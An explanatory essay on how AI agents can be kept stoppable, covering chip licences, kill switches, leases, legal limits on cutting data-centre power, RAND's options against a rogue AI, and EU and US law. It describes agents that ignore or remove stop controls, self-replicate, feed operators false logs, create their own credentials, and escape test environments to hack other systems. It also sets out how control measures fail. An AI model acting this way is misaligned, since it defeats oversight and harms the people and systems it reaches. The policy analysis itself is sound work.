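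PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports that Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip as a warning about hardware weaknesses that nobody can patch. The US government promoted this encryption device in the 1990s, and it gave officials a way to read the messages. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The chip is an equally good warning to supporters of licences, because device owners might find a way around those too.

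Nvidia accepts some forms of remote control. It contrasts a switch in the hardware with the software that lets people wipe a lost phone, which the owner can turn off and the manufacturer can repair. Those features suit a willing owner, but an unwilling one could simply turn the control off. Nvidia also objects to switches that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but a licensing scheme could be public, and buyers could agree to it when they bought the chip.

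US lawmakers have so far focused on where chips go. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would make manufacturers add technology that detects when a chip has been moved abroad illegally. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the bill leaves room for further measures, including remote kill switches, but does not require them. Location tracking alone would not keep an agent dependent on outside infrastructure, because the chip keeps working wherever it is. If chips later needed a renewable licence to run, tracking could help the licensor decide whose renewal to refuse.

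### Training an agent to stay stoppable

A developer can also try to train an agent not to remove its external dependencies. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that puts safety ahead of the model's other aims when they conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight while methods for checking an AI's values are still poor. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, try to escape their control or resist being shut down.

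Anthropic asks Claude to commit to accepting correction even when it is confident that it is right, because training may go wrong without anyone noticing, including Claude. A model with subtly bad values might be quite sure of them, so it could resist correction if, like the robot in the off-switch game, it accepted correction only while uncertain.

The constitution also says that if Claude has strong evidence that its weights have been stolen, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not deceive anyone, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. If the training worked, a thief would get a model that tended not to help them, so some of the protection of a hosted model would extend to weights outside the developer's control.

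A disposition of this kind supports a tether but is not itself one. It helps with the second and third conditions, because an agent that isn't looking for a substitute or for a way into the check is less likely to find either. It can also be present in every copy of the weights. But if the training fails, as the tests of stop requests show it sometimes does, nobody outside the model has anything to withdraw. A thief with the weights could also train the disposition away. It is most useful where a provider still controls the model and can act when the training falls short.

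### A stop that obeys its owner and resists everyone else

An agent's owner wants a stop mechanism that works for the owner and nobody else, but these two aims conflict. The conflict is sharpest when a government builds an agent to operate inside an opponent's network, because the opponent will look for the mechanism too. If a simple message stops the agent, the opponent can send it, much as Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering a domain name that anyone could have bought.

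The owner can require a secret key, as the Mozi botnet's update did. Outsiders then can't stop the agent, even those with every right to. A hospital whose systems the agent had wrongly entered would have to find the owner and persuade them to act. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, when it didn't know whose agents were attacking it, and neither did their owner.

An agent that can survive an opponent's attempts to remove it has to cope with losing machines, accounts and connections. The same skills would help it survive if its owner cut off those resources to shut it down. Training poses a similar problem, since an agent that has learned to treat unexpected stop orders as enemy tricks may treat a genuine one the same way.

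A lease resolves part of the conflict. If the owner loses the key, an agent on a lease halts, whereas one waiting for a stop command keeps running. An opponent can't take over the agent by forging a renewal and can only cut it off. But an opponent would want to do that, and regular contact with the owner might reveal the agent. A military owner would therefore be tempted to grant long leases or let the agent keep running when a lease isn't renewed. In general, the more users value an agent's ability to work alone, the less outside dependence they are likely to accept.

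### Models that anyone can already download

Most of these designs do little to stop someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model and can delete a permission check or retrain the weights. Alspach reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said at the company's launch event that such models "are literally everywhere, including in the hands of the adversary". Kurtz was promoting a product that works on agents whose owners have installed it.

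The remaining shutdown points are the other things the agent needs, such as a rented computer or a payment service. They work only while the operator can't find a less careful supplier, and they don't stop an operator who owns the machine.

Chip licences would reach that operator too, but slowly, because the millions of chips Nvidia has already shipped would keep working without one until they wore out or became too slow to be worth running. A firmware update could add licences to some of these chips, but owners who wanted to avoid licensing would try not to install it. Licensing only the large groups of chips that companies use for training would not help either.

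Developers have more choice about models they have not yet released. A company can first offer a new model only through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later or not at all. Customers who can't run the model themselves lose the privacy and independence that Hugging Face found it needed during an attack.

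## Who can cut the supply, and the costs of keeping that power

An AI company that keeps a model on its own servers can stop every agent that depends on that model, and a government with authority over the company may be able to order it to do so. Cloud companies, banks, network operators and electricity utilities have similar power over other things agents need. They differ in how quickly they can act, how many bystanders they would harm and whether the law lets them act. Because this power can also cause outages or be used for private interests, some customers and developers want to escape it.

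### Why US authorities could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the electricity to a data centre fast enough to stop an AI system running there. Their analysis covers a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. It excludes civilisational emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and agents that can move to other computers faster than anyone can issue an order, since cutting the power probably won't stop them.

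In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no way to stop the agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It also feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

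Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps. The earlier ones are monitoring the agent, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre's machines and disconnecting the data centre's network. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. A capable agent could prolong this by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

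They identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that nobody can find the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be at any of many smaller, less visible sites. The legal problems are more basic. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away.

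Backup power is another weakness, since it kept data centres running in the two recent grid disconnections that Colgan and colleagues cite. The US government sometimes relies on it. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning, according to *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026).

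Some new data centres may never connect to the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt site in West Texas with its own gas-fired power. Microsoft and Chevron are developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, 30 miles away. These companies want electricity sooner than utilities can supply it, but their plans would also remove the utility as a shutdown point. The sites would still need gas, so a fuel supplier might become the outside party that can cut the supply.

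### Measures that affect fewer people

Most other measures are more precise than a power cut. The times in this table are rough estimates, because nobody has tried most of these measures on an AI agent.

| Measure | Speed | Who else it could harm | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes, once the provider knows which one | Legitimate users of that account | One provider per account |
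| Slow or stop particular machines | Minutes to hours | Other customers on those machines | The cloud company or data centre operator |
| Block payments | Days or more, if the agent has savings | Customers flagged by mistake | Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Block network traffic | Hours or more | Others who share the connection | Every network company that serves the site |
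| Remove the software under a warrant | Weeks or months, with preparation | Computer owners, if the removal goes wrong | Investigators, a court and often foreign police |
| Cut grid power | Too slow under current US law | Everyone who uses the data centre | Probably a court and a utility, and whoever runs the backup power |
| Disrupt the internet worldwide | Uncertain | Almost everyone | At least a dozen organisations in several countries |

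Suspending an account is the obvious first step because it takes little effort and is easy to reverse. A provider can do it on early signs of trouble and save harsher measures for when the evidence is stronger. But someone has to identify the account first, which took Anthropic about ten days in the 2025 espionage case. Cloud companies typically check little more than payment details when an individual signs up, so an attacker may be able to return under another name.

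Payment controls have similar gaps. Small cryptocurrency exchanges are less likely than large ones to follow identity rules, and an agent with money in reserve can keep running for a while after its income stops.

Blocking an agent's network access requires many private companies to cooperate, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed route could defeat the effort. They describe the legal powers to compel those companies as ill-suited, untested or both. Warrants have worked against botnets, but those ran on computers whose owners did not want the software.

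### An agent that has spread around the world

These measures work best when defenders know roughly where the agent is. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread worldwide, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat to humanity and the US government. The report examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

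The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how many computers this would disable, since buildings provide some shielding. The pulses could also cripple power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer thinks these problems probably rule the option out.

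Shutting down the internet is difficult because no single organisation runs it. The system that translates domain names into numerical addresses relies on 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers it a more manageable target than the routes between networks. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after a shutdown, and a capable AI might not need domain names. Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected computers and coordinate that work without the internet.

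The third response is to release other AI programs that either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or find and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. The new programs would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent, which could make them hard to control. A built-in kill switch would let people stop them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

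Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan with their partners before a crisis and focus mainly on preventing one. Vermeer deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so these doubts about reliability do not apply to an agent that is still in one place.

### Why time and borders matter

If no one acts quickly, the authorities may face copies all over the world instead of one agent in a known building. In tests by Air and colleagues, agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves to a poorly defended server. At that rate, an agent could make at least 24 copies in a day, even if none of the copies made more. Real servers would be harder to break into, but an agent that expects a power cut needs only one copy somewhere else.

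If that copy is abroad, a US court cannot simply order the local utility to disconnect it. Investigators need help from another government, as they often did with botnets. An AI company doesn't have this problem with its hosted models, because it can close a customer's account wherever the customer is. This makes a hosted model an unusual shutdown point, one that works both quickly and across borders. It also gives the company's home government influence over customers in other countries.

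### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring an off switch, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending and the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to give a human overseer a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a safe halt. Article 26 requires organisations to suspend their use of such a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

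Article 14 does not require an external dependency. A maker could comply by building a stop command into the system's own software, the kind of control that some agents in laboratory tests have ignored or removed. An agent that only manages someone's email would probably not count as high-risk.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate them and restrict their sale in the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers apply to the provider, they could lead a company to withdraw a hosted model, but they would not stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

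The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law.

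### What US law requires

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to maintain the ability to shut their models down.

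Congress is considering three bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, goes furthest. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises such a scenario as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend.

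*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes the other two bills, both from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write standards and guidance for controlling agents. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Republican Tom Kean Jr, also aims to keep complex AI systems under human control. None of the three bills was law in late November. Lieu had just won a leadership post among House Democrats, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that he wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January.

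In support of the bill, an opinion piece on Congressman Ted Lieu's website cites OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and three cases since April in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during security tests. In the Claude cases, an outside contractor had wrongly given the models internet access. OpenAI already had the ability the bill would require and could have stopped its agents at any time, but it was slow to do so because staff missed or misjudged the warnings. A duty to monitor agents and respond to alerts would address that failure more directly.

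Colgan and colleagues make the related criticism that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. In their scenario, Homeland Security could order the developer to shut down the model, but the developer would have no way to do it. If the bill's duty covered licensed copies, developers would have to build in a tether or stop handing over the weights. If it also covered open-weight models, developers could hardly release them.

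### Outages, false alarms and sabotage

Anything that can stop many agents at once can also stop them by mistake. Almost all the leading agents use models from three companies, so a fault at one company could interrupt a large share of them. The potential harm from such an interruption is growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the country can protect itself from the risks. A water utility might not be able to wait an hour for the software that controls its pumps, even though a shop could wait that long for its email agent.

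False alarms would also be common if dangerous agents are rare. Suppose a provider monitors a million agents and one of them is dangerous. The provider's monitor has a 90 percent chance of catching that agent and wrongly flags one harmless agent in 10,000. It would flag about 100 harmless agents and probably the dangerous one. If the provider automatically stopped every flagged agent, about 99 percent of the shutdowns would be mistakes.

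Criminals might also cause a shutdown deliberately. If agents run on a lease and fail closed, a flood of traffic like the one aimed at WannaCry's kill-switch domain could overwhelm the renewal service and stop them all, without the attacker breaking into anything. Longer leases would give the service's owner more time to recover, but would also slow shutdowns.

### When the customer doesn't trust the supplier

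Customers also have to trust whoever controls a shutdown point. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. A business in another country could lose its agents because of a US government decision that it had no part in and could not easily challenge.

The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's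 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

That argument applies to any external dependency that a supplier controls. An army that relies on a supplier's model cannot be certain that the supplier won't change or withdraw it during an operation, even if the supplier means well. The ruling does not show that Anthropic would have done this. The government may also have had motives other than security. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

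A customer with this worry will want a copy of the model that the supplier cannot control. The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario had such a copy, so the developer could not stop its agent.

### Why developers want to depend less on platforms

Developers have commercial reasons to remove shutdown points. Qu and colleagues point out that many of the risks to a working agent come from the platforms it uses. A platform can change its rules, suspend the agent's account or limit how often the agent may use a service. An agent that can move elsewhere is less exposed to these risks, so its developer can expect to earn more from it over time.

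A developer who wants to be free of platforms may still want to control the agent. As long as the developer collects the profits, a court can usually find someone to order to stop the agent. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to give up control anyway, by releasing agents anonymously as experiments. Legal penalties would do little to deter these developers.

For those cases, Qu and colleagues suggest that the law might treat an agent somewhat like a company. A court could then fine it, require it to carry insurance, or freeze its money. People who helped deploy it would remain liable, so they could not use the agent to avoid responsibility. Freezing its money may be difficult if it holds cryptocurrency, because a court would have to wait until the agent tried to spend it through an exchange or a supplier that obeys court orders.

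### Ways to limit the power to stop agents

One response to the fear of abuse is to divide the authority to stop an agent. Suppose three organisations each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown and a 20 percent chance of failing to order one that is needed. If their mistakes are independent, the overall chance of each kind of error depends heavily on how many organisations must agree.

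| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of missing a necessary one |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, acting alone | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of the three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% |

Requiring two of the three reduces both kinds of mistake compared with relying on one organisation, while requiring all three would block about half of the necessary shutdowns. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same faulty report. Agreement also takes time, so the organisations would need to practise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND rehearsed part of such a crisis four times, with participants playing the president's top security advisers and recommending a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A similar exercise could include the AI and cloud companies that would have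 to carry out a shutdown.

Notice and a right of appeal would also limit abuse, but advance notice could give a dangerous agent time to copy itself. It would be better to suspend the agent first, then immediately explain the decision to its owner and hold a quick review. This is fairest when the suspension is easy to reverse and destroys no data. Ordinary courts are too slow, because a business that has lost its agents needs an answer within hours or days. The Pentagon dispute produced conflicting rulings a month apart and was still unresolved months after it began.

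McEachran advises organisations to prepare for a shutdown, but a fallback that switches the agent to another model would remove the shutdown point. A hospital could instead plan to continue the work without the agent, using staff or simpler software, as NHS staff turned to paper during the WannaCry attack. This protects patients and keeps the shutdown point, but the hospital has to pay for staff and training it may rarely need.

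Limiting tethers to high-risk agents would reduce most of these drawbacks. Suppose the provider in the earlier example applied automatic shutdown only to the 10,000 agents with the most dangerous abilities, and the one dangerous agent was among them. The monitor would then flag about one harmless agent instead of 100. Agents outside that group could run on whatever their owners chose, and an attack on the renewal service would not affect them.

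Deciding which agents belong in the high-risk group is difficult. The AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended use, but a general-purpose agent can take on new tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, were supposed to be taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A rule based on what an agent can do, and which systems it could reach if its restrictions failed, would be more likely to cover such agents.
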